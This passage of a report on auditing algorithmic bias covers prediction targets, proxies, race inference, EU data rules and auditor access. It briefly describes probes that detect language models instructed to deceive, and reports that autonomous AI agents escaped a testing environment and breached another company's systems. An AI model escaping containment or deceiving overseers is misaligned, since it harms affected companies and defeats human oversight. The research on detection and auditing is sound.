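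The disparity arose because the developer had trained the algorithm to predict medical costs. It predicted them about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate cost predictions understated how ill Black patients were. All the patients had insurance, but poorer patients may still struggle to get time off work, transport or childcare, and Black patients may trust doctors less or receive worse treatment from them.

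An auditor who checked the scores against costs would have found almost no bias. To test the choice of target, the auditor has to check the scores against a separate measure of what the institution wants to know, in this case illness.

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target. They looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3%:

| Target | Black patients' share of the top 3% | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
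|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those chosen. The patients chosen this way accounted for less of the total cost but more of the total illness than those chosen by predicted cost.

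Many accounts of the study cite a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) wrongly attributes the increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

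The algorithm's developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then tried a target that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

This was a test on existing data, and the researchers only hoped to include the improvement in a future version. The patient records are now more than a decade old. The study is therefore strong evidence of how a target can cause bias, but weak evidence of how hospitals' current software behaves. Two later groups of researchers have returned to the case to look for other ways to find or reduce this kind of bias.

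### Unrepresentative samples

Software may make more errors for a group because its training data contain too few members of that group. To test this, developers can train the software on increasing amounts of the group's data and measure its error rate for that group each time. If the rate keeps falling, more data should help. If it levels off while still higher than another group's, the cause probably lies elsewhere. Just counting the group's members in the data is a poor test, since a small sample may be enough if the group resembles everyone else.

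Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, turned this idea into a method that needs only a small part of the dataset. They train a network to compress and reconstruct each group's records, then use its errors to estimate how many examples the group requires. A balanced sample should be enough unless pooling the groups makes the records harder to learn, in which case the developer should collect more from the disadvantaged group. A large difference between the groups' estimates for the same target suggests that the target means something different for each group.

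They tried this on the health-cost case with 1,024 patients. When they used cost to define high risk, the Black and white patients in that category differed clearly, by 0.47 on the method's logarithmic scale. When they used chronic conditions, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This suggested that the problem was the choice of target, which more data would not have fixed. On chest X-rays, by contrast, collecting the data that the method recommended reduced the gaps in accuracy by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis.

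A small difference between groups doesn't prove that an algorithm is predicting the right target. A count of diagnosed conditions, for example, may miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor.

### Distorted records and proxies

Even a sensible target can rest on records that past discrimination has distorted. In the COMPAS dispute, arrest records were in doubt. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites research from Seattle, where police concentrated on certain areas and arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than white people who did the same. The researchers could show this because they estimated who delivered drugs from surveys and observation instead of police records. Other researchers compared speeding tickets with the movement of mobile phones. An employer could similarly compare managers' ratings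 with sales or completed work, if it has figures that the managers did not influence.

Inputs can also cause bias by acting as proxies for a protected trait. Removing race from the data achieves little if the postcode remains. Developers often include every available input, assuming that extra information can only improve a prediction. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that extra inputs can make predictions worse when the target is distorted.

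If two people have the same number of past arrests and one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch more of them. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend in future. But heavier policing makes another arrest more likely. Adding the neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its prediction of arrests but worsens its prediction of crime.

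Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded one, Z one input and X all the other inputs. Suppose that, among people with the same X, Z is positively correlated with Y′ but negatively correlated or uncorrelated with Y. If the model is linear in Z, leaving Z out will reduce its mean squared error in predicting Y. The same holds with the signs reversed.

An auditor can calculate the correlation with Y′ but usually not the one with Y, the true outcome, because nobody has recorded it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore used 25,918 felony arrest cases to simulate future crime under a range of assumptions. Whether leaving out the neighbourhood helped or hurt depended on the assumption. The simulations identify the assumption a developer would have to defend, though they don't settle which model is better.

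For health care, the researchers had a measure of need in a synthetic version of the 2019 study's data, which that study's team had released. They trained two models to predict costs, one using all the available data and the other leaving out past costs and demographic traits. At every programme size, the model with fewer inputs selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. A hospital that has to keep predicting cost could therefore still reduce the bias by leaving out those inputs.

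Ferrara proposes a more direct search for proxies. The auditor calculates how much each input contributed to each person's score, then trains a second model to predict the person's protected trait from those contributions. If the predictions are better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the software treats the groups differently. That conclusion seems too strong, because the predictions would also be better than chance if men had more of some relevant qualification. A positive result is better treated as a reason to examine which inputs made the predictions possible.

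### The cut-off score

A cut-off can create a large gap from scores that differ only slightly. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women score at least 70, while 50 men and 48 women score at least 65. The impact ratio is 0.5 at a cut-off of 70 and 0.96 at 65. An auditor can detect this effect by recalculating the ratio at every cut-off the employer might reasonably use. If the gap is large only near the current cut-off, the employer should have to explain why it chose that score.

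If the gap persists at every cut-off, the cause probably lies earlier in the process. This was true of the health algorithm. When Obermeyer and colleagues swapped healthier white patients for sicker Black ones, the share of Black patients rose at every cut-off above the 50th percentile. Moving the 97th-percentile cut-off would have changed how many patients qualified but would not have corrected the bias.

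### How staff use the output

Software that only makes recommendations affects people through the staff who act on them. In the 2019 study, 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random among those with similar scores, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health had been chosen. The doctors' judgment therefore corrected very little of the algorithm's bias.

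In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to biased recommendations. They asked 528 people online to choose three of five job applicants in four minutes. Four of the applicants were qualified: two were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. Earlier raters had judged these four applicants' work histories to be about equally good. Participants who chose only qualified applicants had to pick two from one group and one from the other.

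For high-status jobs, participants picked mostly white applicants 49% of the time, whether they saw no recommendations or unbiased ones. When simulated AI moderately favoured white applicants, recommending them 74% of the time, participants favoured them 75% of the time. The figure rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white applicants and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white applicants. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices.

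These participants would have shown no bias if tested without the software, so only a test of both together could reveal how closely they would copy it. But the participants were not professional recruiters, and no real applicant lost a job. Other studies have found weaker effects. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in only 7% of cases.

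Evidence from real recruiters is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search for suitable people and contact them. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates, and recruiters could use or ignore the list. The rate at which women were chosen, divided by the rate for men, was 0.699 for the software's top recommendations, 0.813 for recruiters who ignored the list and 0.854 for those who looked at it. Among people whom recruiters contacted directly from the list, the ratio was 0.791, so recruiters corrected some but not all of the software's bias.

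This doesn't prove that combining people and software caused the improvement. Recruiters chose when to consult the list, partly based on the job's difficulty and industry, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed from the others in other ways. Kaya also works for Jobindex. A stronger test would randomly assign vacancies to recruiters with and without the list, and compare both sets of decisions with the software's selections.

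Warning staff about bias might help them correct it. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 non-experts decide mock parole cases. Participants who saw a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias made fairer decisions than they did unaided, but only marginally fairer than when they saw AI recommendations without the chart. Because the researchers had balanced the recommendations and generated the bias figures at random, the experiment doesn't establish that people can correct an AI that really is biased.

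### Feedback into new data

Decisions also shape the data used to train the next version. Jobindex trained its software on candidates' responses to recruiters who contacted them. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the software may have picked up bias from the period when recruiters could see names and photos. Jobindex later hid both, but this did not change the older data. Jobindex did not retrain the software during the 27-month study, so recommendations from that period could not have fed back into it.

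Feedback can also hide a mistake, since an employer has no performance data on the people it rejected. If software rejects everyone with a career break, the new data will contain no evidence that the penalty is wrong. Pfohl and colleagues show that when people enter a dataset partly because of their outcome and their group, a model that is accurate within the data can be biased outside it. An auditor can't detect this bias from the data without knowing how people entered it.

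The most informative test is to give a chance to some people whom the software would reject. An employer could interview a small random sample of these applicants, hire those who do well, and compare their work with that of other employees. A lender could do the same with a limited number of loans. This costs money, and some of the loans will fail. Comparing successive versions of the software is cheaper, and can at least show whether a gap grows each time the developer retrains it.

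### Auditing the purpose

Most of these tests do not evaluate the institution's objective. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit that starts after the institution has chosen its objective "may certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation". They call this risk "bias laundering". For example, a welfare agency's fraud software might have the same error rates for every group and still serve a punitive policy that the agency should not have automated. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who chose the objective and what alternatives they considered, who controls the system, who benefits from it, who suffers from its errors, and who can challenge its decisions.

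An obvious objection is that unelected auditors have no authority to judge policy. Two auditors with different politics could reach opposite verdicts on the same system, so developers couldn't know in advance what would pass. Ragnedda and Ruiu agree that auditors should not replace legislators, courts or the people affected. But they argue that the objective is already a policy choice, and that treating it as a technical detail protects whoever chose it from scrutiny.

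The reply is strong against auditors who want to veto a policy, but much weaker against those who check whether a target serves the institution's stated purpose. The health algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, so an auditor could have reported that it understated Black patients' needs without taking any view on how hospitals should ration care.

Even this case involved some judgment, because the programme was also meant partly to reduce costs, and predicting costs was reasonable for that purpose. An auditor had no authority to decide which aim came first, but could have published how each prediction target would change the mix of patients, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, and named whoever chose the target. The hospital would then have had to defend its choice. An auditor paid by the hospital has little incentive to raise the issue, so a rule would probably have to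 require auditors to do so. Ragnedda and Ruiu suggest adding their questions to existing impact assessments and procurement reviews.

Sometimes the dispute is about whether to use software at all. Kusner and Loftus consider it a warning sign when a trait such as ethnicity influences nearly all the available information, because an algorithm may then hide a problem that needs a more fundamental change. A legislature, regulator or court should decide whether to use software in such cases. The auditor should at least state in the report that the audit did not assess whether the software's purpose was justified, so that nobody can present equal error rates as approval of the policy.

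## The demographic data and system access an auditor needs

To calculate an impact ratio for women, an auditor needs to know which applicants are women. To trace a disparity to its cause, the auditor also needs some access to the system and its records. Many companies have never collected the demographic data, and most are reluctant to open their systems to outsiders. Missing demographic data are already at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, where Workday says the records obtained contain no ages.

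### Self-report and linked records

The simplest way to learn someone's race, sex or disability is to ask. Researchers generally treat the answers as true and check other methods against them. But applicants can't be sure that the recruiter won't see what they write. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) mentions that consumers are reluctant to answer and concerned about how companies would use the information. People who expect discrimination have the most reason to leave the question blank, so those who answer may not be typical of their group. An auditor can at least calculate the best and worst results that the missing answers could produce.

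Sometimes the law prevents a company from asking people for demographic data. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act originally restricted lenders' collection of this data to stop deliberate discrimination, as *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) explains. As a result, credit card and car loan companies had to show that they did not discriminate by race, but could not ask applicants their race, except in a voluntary question for checking compliance (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, *Fairness Under Unawareness*, 2018).

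An auditor can instead link applicants to records that another organisation holds. North Carolina's voter file, for example, lists voters' self-reported race. Linking doesn't require applicants to answer a prospective employer's questions, and it can work for decisions made years ago. But two people may share a name, some applicants won't appear in the other records, and the applicants probably never agreed to this use of their data. Privacy rules may also stop government agencies from sharing records with each other.

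### Inferring race from surname and address

Where neither method is possible, US researchers and regulators often infer race from a person's surname and address. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on the racial make-up of each surname with figures on where members of each racial group live. For a surname s and a neighbourhood g, the probability that a person belongs to racial group r is

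P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in the neighbourhood. The sum runs over all racial groups.

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are White. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 1 in every 100,000 Black people in the country and 4 in every 100,000 White people. Only the ratio of 1 to 4 matters, so the probability that the applicant is Black is

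(0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4) = 0.6 / 2.2 ≈ 27%

The surname alone suggested that the applicant was more likely to be Black, but the address reverses that. Using the neighbourhood's own racial make-up here would be a mistake. If the country had five times as many White people as Black people, this neighbourhood would have 20 White residents for every Black one. Putting that ratio into the formula would count the country's White majority twice, because the surname figures already reflect it.

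The method assumes that, within a racial group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that this assumption can fail for broad categories. For example, the census counts people of Chinese, Indian and Filipino descent as Asian, but an Asian person called Gupta is more likely than other Asian people to live in the eastern United States. The researchers still found the method's probabilities generally accurate and well calibrated.

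The census figures also have gaps. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), the census often undercounts minorities, and its surname files omit many minority surnames because too few people have them. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), which applies the method to LinkedIn's members, cites evidence that it works less well for younger people, possibly because the census data are old. That would be a particular problem for an employer that mostly recruits graduates.

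### How inferred race distorts a disparity

An auditor still has to turn these probabilities into a measured disparity. One way is to assign each person to a group if their probability of belonging to it passes a cut-off, such as 50%. Another is to weight people by their probabilities, so that someone with a 27% probability of being Black counts as 0.27 of a Black applicant and 0.73 of a White one.

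Chen and colleagues use an invented lender to show the trouble with cut-offs. One neighbourhood has 70 members of group A and 30 of group B, all with high incomes. Another has 30 members of A and 70 of B, all with low incomes. The lender approves everyone with a high income and nobody else, so it approves 70% of A and 30% of B, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who knows only people's addresses will assign everyone in the richer neighbourhood to A and everyone in the poorer one to B, and will therefore measure a gap of 100 points.

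Weighting gives the right answer for this lender, because neighbours have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. But suppose another lender ignores income and simply discriminates, approving 70% of A and 30% of B in both neighbourhoods. The true gap is still 40 points, yet the neighbourhoods' overall approval rates are now 58% and 42%, and both methods miss most of the gap:

| | True gap | Gap measured with a cut-off | Gap measured with weighting |
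|---|---|---|---|
| Lender that decides by income | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Lender that decides by group | 40 points | 16 points | 6 points |

The discriminating lender's true impact ratio is 0.43. Weighting would put it at 0.88, which passes the four-fifths rule.

Chen and colleagues proved a general result that explains this. With enough data, the weighted estimate of a group's approval rate is wrong by

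−E[Cov(membership, approval | surname and address)] / (the group's share of all applicants)

The covariance measures how strongly group membership and approval are still associated among people with the same surname and address. It is zero for the lender that decides by income, and 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.084 in each neighbourhood for the lender that discriminates. Group A makes up half of the applicants, so weighting underestimates its approval rate at the second lender by 0.084 / 0.5, or about 17 percentage points. An auditor who relies on weighting will therefore tend to understate discrimination when people are treated worse than neighbours with the same surname.

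The error can be just as serious with real people. McCartan and colleagues tested the methods on North Carolina's voter file, which records each voter's stated race. The gap between Black and White voters in registering as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points, but the most popular method based on BISG estimated it at 24.1. Their own method, BIRDiE, estimated it at 48.5 from the same probabilities. BIRDiE assumes that surnames don't help predict the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the other recorded characteristics. That seems reasonable for party registration but is much less safe for hiring software that reads applicants' names, since the software may favour some names over others.

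Confidence intervals reveal little about these errors. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) points out that the usual intervals leave out uncertainty about the race probabilities. Collecting data on more applicants narrows the interval without removing the bias, so an auditor can become very confident in a wrong figure.

In 2013, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG estimates to detect racial disparities in car lending, and the estimates supported a $98 million fine against a large lender. The case was controversial, partly because other analyses found that the method overstated disparities. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* found that the error can go in either direction in regressions of prices. An auditor who has self-reported data for even a few thousand applicants should check the inferred figures against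 that data before accusing or clearing anyone.

Inferring applicants' demographics also creates a privacy risk. A 27% probability that an applicant belongs to a particular group is useful when an auditor adds up estimates for thousands of applicants, but a recruiter could misuse it if the company stored it in the applicant's file. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) explores ways to estimate fairness for whole groups while protecting each person's privacy.

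### European rules on sensitive data

Article 9 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, generally bans the processing of personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, political opinions or trade union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, data about health or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. Age and sex are not on the list, so an employer can compare men with women under the GDPR's ordinary rules. Inferring ethnicity from surnames probably doesn't avoid the ban, which applies to any personal data "revealing" ethnic origin.

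*On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) points out that the law forbids discrimination based on sensitive traits and expects organisations to test AI systems for it, yet generally forbids collecting data on those traits. Article 9 of the GDPR lists ten exceptions to this ban. For example, an organisation may process the data with a person's explicit consent. It may also do so for a substantial public interest if an EU or national law authorises the processing and includes safeguards.

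Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allowed developers of high-risk AI systems, which include hiring tools, to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. *It's complicated* (2025) notes that critics often overlook that the Act gives developers rights as well as burdens.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, deleted Article 10(5) and moved its permission to a new Article 4a. The new article also covers deployers of high-risk systems and the developers and deployers of other AI systems. Lawmakers extended the permission because deployers can also cause bias, and because tools outside the high-risk category, such as some that assess permit applications, can shut people out of public services.

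The processing must be "strictly necessary". EU data protection authorities had listed the use of sensitive data for bias detection among their key concerns, according to Mondaq. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reports that the Council, which represents national governments, reinstated the strict standard in its negotiating position. Article 4a sets six conditions:

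- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
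- The organisation deletes the data when it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

These are sensible privacy safeguards, but the ban on access by other parties could obstruct an independent audit. It is unclear from the article whether the ban applies to an outside auditor who works under contract on the company's own computers. If it does, the auditor may have to write the test, let the company run it and accept the resulting totals. The deletion rule requires a company to delete the sensitive data that showed the bias once it has corrected its software. The company could keep anonymous totals, but nobody could recheck them against individual records or use the deleted data to find the people whom the bias had harmed.

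*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the safeguards into practical questions for developers of recruitment software, such as whether logs record who opened the data, when and for what purpose, and whether outsiders can reach the data through cloud storage or a test environment. The questions follow the numbering of the deleted article, but the Omnibus kept that article's safeguards.

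Article 4a explicitly imposes no duty to test on deployers or on developers of systems that are not high-risk. Article 10 will require developers of high-risk systems to look for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the duties for systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers hiring tools, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, the AI Act allows developers of hiring tools to use sensitive data to test for racial bias but does not require them to test.

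A separate reform of the GDPR is still under negotiation. In October, White (2026) reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council of the EU had agreed its position but the European Parliament had not. The reform seems unlikely to help auditors much because, as the Council describes it, the European Commission's proposed exception for AI covers only sensitive data that an organisation processes unintentionally. An auditor who deliberately collected applicants' ethnicity could not rely on it.

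### Levels of access

An auditor also needs access to the system. Policy debates often describe this as a scale from "black box", where the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, to "white box", where the auditor can inspect the model itself. For a bias audit, the surrounding records matter as well:

| What the auditor can examine | What this allows for a hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit test applications and see which ones the software recommends |
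| Scores | See how narrowly applicants missed, and recalculate the impact ratio at every cut-off |
| Internals, such as the model's parameters and intermediate calculations | Study how the model reaches a score, and check whether a reported output is genuine |
| Training data | Check what the developer trained the model to predict, and how well the data represent each group |
| Logs | Find out how the software scored real applicants, with which version, and what recruiters did next |
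| Documentation | Learn the tool's stated purpose, who chose the target and what tests the developer has already run |

Without logs, an auditor with full access to a system's internals could not determine how many women an employer had rejected. Most auditors would find the kind of records that Obermeyer and colleagues used to trace the bias in the health-care algorithm more useful than the source code. Documentation alone is even less useful, because an auditor who reads it without analysing data, as HireVue's did, cannot measure how a system treats people.

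Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define auditability as a system's capacity for systematic and independent evaluation. They say it depends on documentation, traceable data and logs, as well as on whether people can understand the model. They report that AI developers often regard documentation as optional and too slow, partly because the developers work on several projects at once. Documentation rules for AI are also less clear and less strictly enforced than those in health care. If a company never kept the records an auditor needs, promising full access later doesn't make up for their absence.

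### How much access an audit needs

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, compared the value of access with that of data, meaning the number of queries the auditor can make, and compute, measured by the size of the auditor's own model. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They ran every combination of the three resources 64 times.

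| Audit task | Systems audited | Queries | Size of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters |
| Decide whether a developer reported the model's real response | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters |
| Decide whether a language model's reply is a lie | Mistral Small 3.1 24B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,186 to 30,000 parameters |

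For the fairness task, the researchers trained each classifier on its own artificial dataset, which described each person by five characteristics, including group membership. To produce a wide range of gaps between the groups, they penalised some classifiers during training for treating the groups differently and rewarded others for it. The probe then received a set of queries, half from each group, with the classifier's responses.

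Data and compute mattered more than access. Enlarging the probe reduced its average error by 2 to 10 percentage points. With reasonably large probes, extra queries reduced the error by 4 to 10 points, while revealing the classifier's score and internal layers reduced it by only 1 to 3. The small benefit from access is expected because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to measure it. The auditor's main difficulty is chance variation in the sample. With 50 people in each group and selection rates near 50%, the measured gap has a standard error of about ten points.

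Access mattered much more for detecting manipulated evidence. A company can present evidence selectively, so an auditor needs to be able to check it. Goyal and colleagues measured success as the chance that the probe would rate a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the final predictions stayed at about 0.5, regardless of its size or number of queries. On average, access to the classifier's score added 0.08, the internal layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

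Lie detection also improved with access to the model's internal layers, and the first layer helped most. The researchers used conversations in which a user asked whether a statement was true and the model had hidden instructions either to answer honestly or to deceive. On the same measure, the internal layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with that layer and 100 conversations reached 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 conversations and no internal layers. With that layer and 3,000 conversations, it reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

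These figures apply only to the kind of lie the researchers trained the probe on. On other kinds, its average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind it did no better than guessing for two of the models. More data usually made this worse, and more access sometimes did too, perhaps because the probe learned details specific to its training examples. An auditor who asks a language model why it rejected an applicant shouldn't put much trust in a lie detector that has passed only one type of test.

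Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies could sometimes trade one resource for another. A developer that refuses to reveal its model's internals might allow many more queries instead. That exchange seems well suited to measuring a gap in selection rates if the auditor can trust the outputs. But the experiment on manipulated evidence suggests that an auditor who sees only final predictions may be unable to tell whether to trust them. An audit based mainly on outputs would still need someone with deeper access to check a sample of them.

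The fairness result needs replication on realistic systems, since a classifier with five inputs is far simpler than software that reads résumés. The probe was also given each person's group, which real auditors often don't know. The researchers trained it on 1,155 other classifiers whose true gaps they had already measured, and an auditor of a hiring tool is unlikely to have anything comparable. The study's charts show the best of each set of 64 runs, which probably makes the results look better than they are. But a better method might achieve more with the same resources. The language models are real but date from 2024 and early 2025.

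The study also did not vary access to training data, logs or documentation. Its finding is about measuring a gap, but an auditor needs those records to find its cause. If a law guaranteed only unlimited queries, an auditor could show that a hiring tool favours men, but not whether biased performance reviews or a penalty for career breaks was responsible.

### Trade secrets and outside researchers

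Companies resist giving access largely because it could expose trade secrets or personal data. This concern has some basis. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders extracted training data from models, or worked out some of the models' characteristics, just by sending queries, and deeper access could reveal more.

The objection is much stronger for a model's internals than for its outputs, which paying customers already receive. Disclosing how many men and women a tool recommended, for example, reveals very little about how the tool works. A rejected applicant rarely needs the source code. The objection mainly justifies controlling who sees the material and what they publish. In Houston, secrecy meant that even the school district could not explain its teachers' ratings.

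Once the EU AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems take effect, its amended Article 25 will require some companies to give others access to their systems. When another company becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system, the original provider will usually have to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". The article gives independent auditors no such right, but it suggests that lawmakers consider controlled access feasible.

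Controlled access can mean having auditors work at the company's offices, where they can inspect a system without taking a copy away, but this lets the company set the terms. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that the only outside investigation of the incident consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. A bias auditor working on similar terms might be unable to pursue or publish an unexpected disparity.

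Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators, who have extensive access, with a larger number of outside auditors, who have less access but more independence. A bias audit could use both, with many outsiders querying the tool and a few embedded evaluators checking that the outputs are genuine. To protect applicants' data, the auditor could send the analysis to the company's computers and take away only group totals. This might satisfy Article 4a's ban on access by other parties, as long as no total was small enough to identify anyone. The auditor would still need to confirm that the company had run the analysis on complete data.

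Researchers working without the company's invitation are in the weakest legal position. They can submit paired applications without its cooperation, but its terms of use may forbid automated queries or invented applicants, and it can close their accounts. In a 2024 paper cited by Goyal and colleagues, Longpre and others proposed a safe harbour that would protect good-faith testing of AI systems from such reprisals. Article 4a does not help these researchers because it covers only developers and deployers. To record participants' ethnicity, researchers in Europe need another exception to the GDPR's ban, such as explicit consent or the exception for research and statistics, which also requires a basis in EU or national law.

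People who sue may be able to get more. The GDPR allows the use of sensitive data when it is necessary for a legal claim. A US court can order a company to hand over its records, but it cannot order Workday to hand over ages that nobody recorded.

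## What lets others rely on an audit's verdict

An auditor with the right data and access can work out how a hiring tool treats different groups. Most people who read the result have neither, so they can't repeat the work and must decide how far to trust it. They also need it for different decisions:

| Reader | Decision | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant | Whether to complain, ask for another review or sue | How the version that scored the application treats the applicant's group at that employer |
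| Employer buying the tool | Whether to buy it, and how to set it up | How it treats applicants for similar jobs, at the cut-offs the employer would use |
| Regulator | Whom to investigate or penalise | Figures that companies have calculated in the same way, and a legal standard to compare them with |
| Court | Whether a practice unlawfully harmed particular people | Data and methods from the period in dispute, which the other side's expert can test |

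A single pass-or-fail verdict can't serve everyone who relies on an audit. For example, an audit that pools results from fifty employers may help a buyer compare products, but the average could hide a large gap between groups at one employer.

All four readers depend on assurance, which is a qualified, independent party's stated opinion, based on evidence, that a claim meets set criteria. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) points out that the term has historically implied independence in fields such as accounting, but in AI it also covers companies assessing themselves.

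### The criterion audit

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, propose providing assurance through criterion audits, in which an independent auditor decides whether a system meets the requirements of a particular law or standard. The criteria must be public, the auditor must have standardised training and accreditation, and readers must be able to see at least part of the results. Each criterion must be specific enough for an auditor to decide from the available evidence whether a company has met it. For example, a criterion could require disclosure of the impact ratio for every disfavoured group, whereas a requirement that a tool be fair would be too vague.

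All the authors work for BABL AI, a for-profit company that has used the framework since 2022 for audits under New York City's hiring law. They acknowledge that the company would benefit if audits became widespread. Their paper is therefore a good source on how such audits work in practice, but weaker evidence that they protect anyone.

The audit has five steps:

1. Scoping. The auditor uses a questionnaire or interviews with staff to learn what the tool does and whether the company has tested it for bias.
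2. Documents. The company submits evidence for each criterion. The auditor reviews it, asks for more where necessary and forms a preliminary opinion.
3. Verification. The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by reading official communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation.
4. Publication. The auditor publishes a report that gives the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The company may first check it for factual errors.
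5. Certification. The tool receives a certificate that records whether it passed or failed.

Verification is the step most likely to go wrong. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.7. If someone at the company deletes 20 rejected women from the file, the women's selection rate becomes 35 of 80 and the ratio rises to 0.875. Staff could repeat the calculation in front of the auditor and get the same wrong answer. To catch the deletion, the auditor would have to compare the file with the employer's application records.

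### What the auditor checks

Lam and colleagues wrote 14 audit criteria for New York's law, in three groups. Eight concern the analysis of disparate impact. The company has to define the tool, the dataset, the demographic categories, the favourable outcome and the metric. It must then identify the favoured and disfavoured groups, disclose the impact ratios and, where it uses selection rates, calculate statistical significance. Several of these steps involve choices that could change the result. For instance, counting an interview rather than a job offer as the favourable outcome may give a different ratio. The auditor asks the company to justify its choices and decides whether the justification is reasonable.

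Three criteria concern governance. A person or committee at the company must be accountable for the risk of disparate impact, their duties must be clearly defined, and the company must show that they carried out those duties before the audit. The person or committee must also have enough influence to change the product, so an ethics adviser whom engineers can ignore does not qualify.

The last three criteria require the company to have completed a risk assessment that identifies and evaluates the relevant risks of bias. These risks can affect how the statistics should be calculated. In one of the paper's examples, software displays candidates over several pages, and recruiters are much more likely to contact those on the first page. An impact ratio based on who appears anywhere in the list would miss the effect of page position. The auditor who reads the risk assessment should therefore alert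 the colleague checking the figures to such risks.

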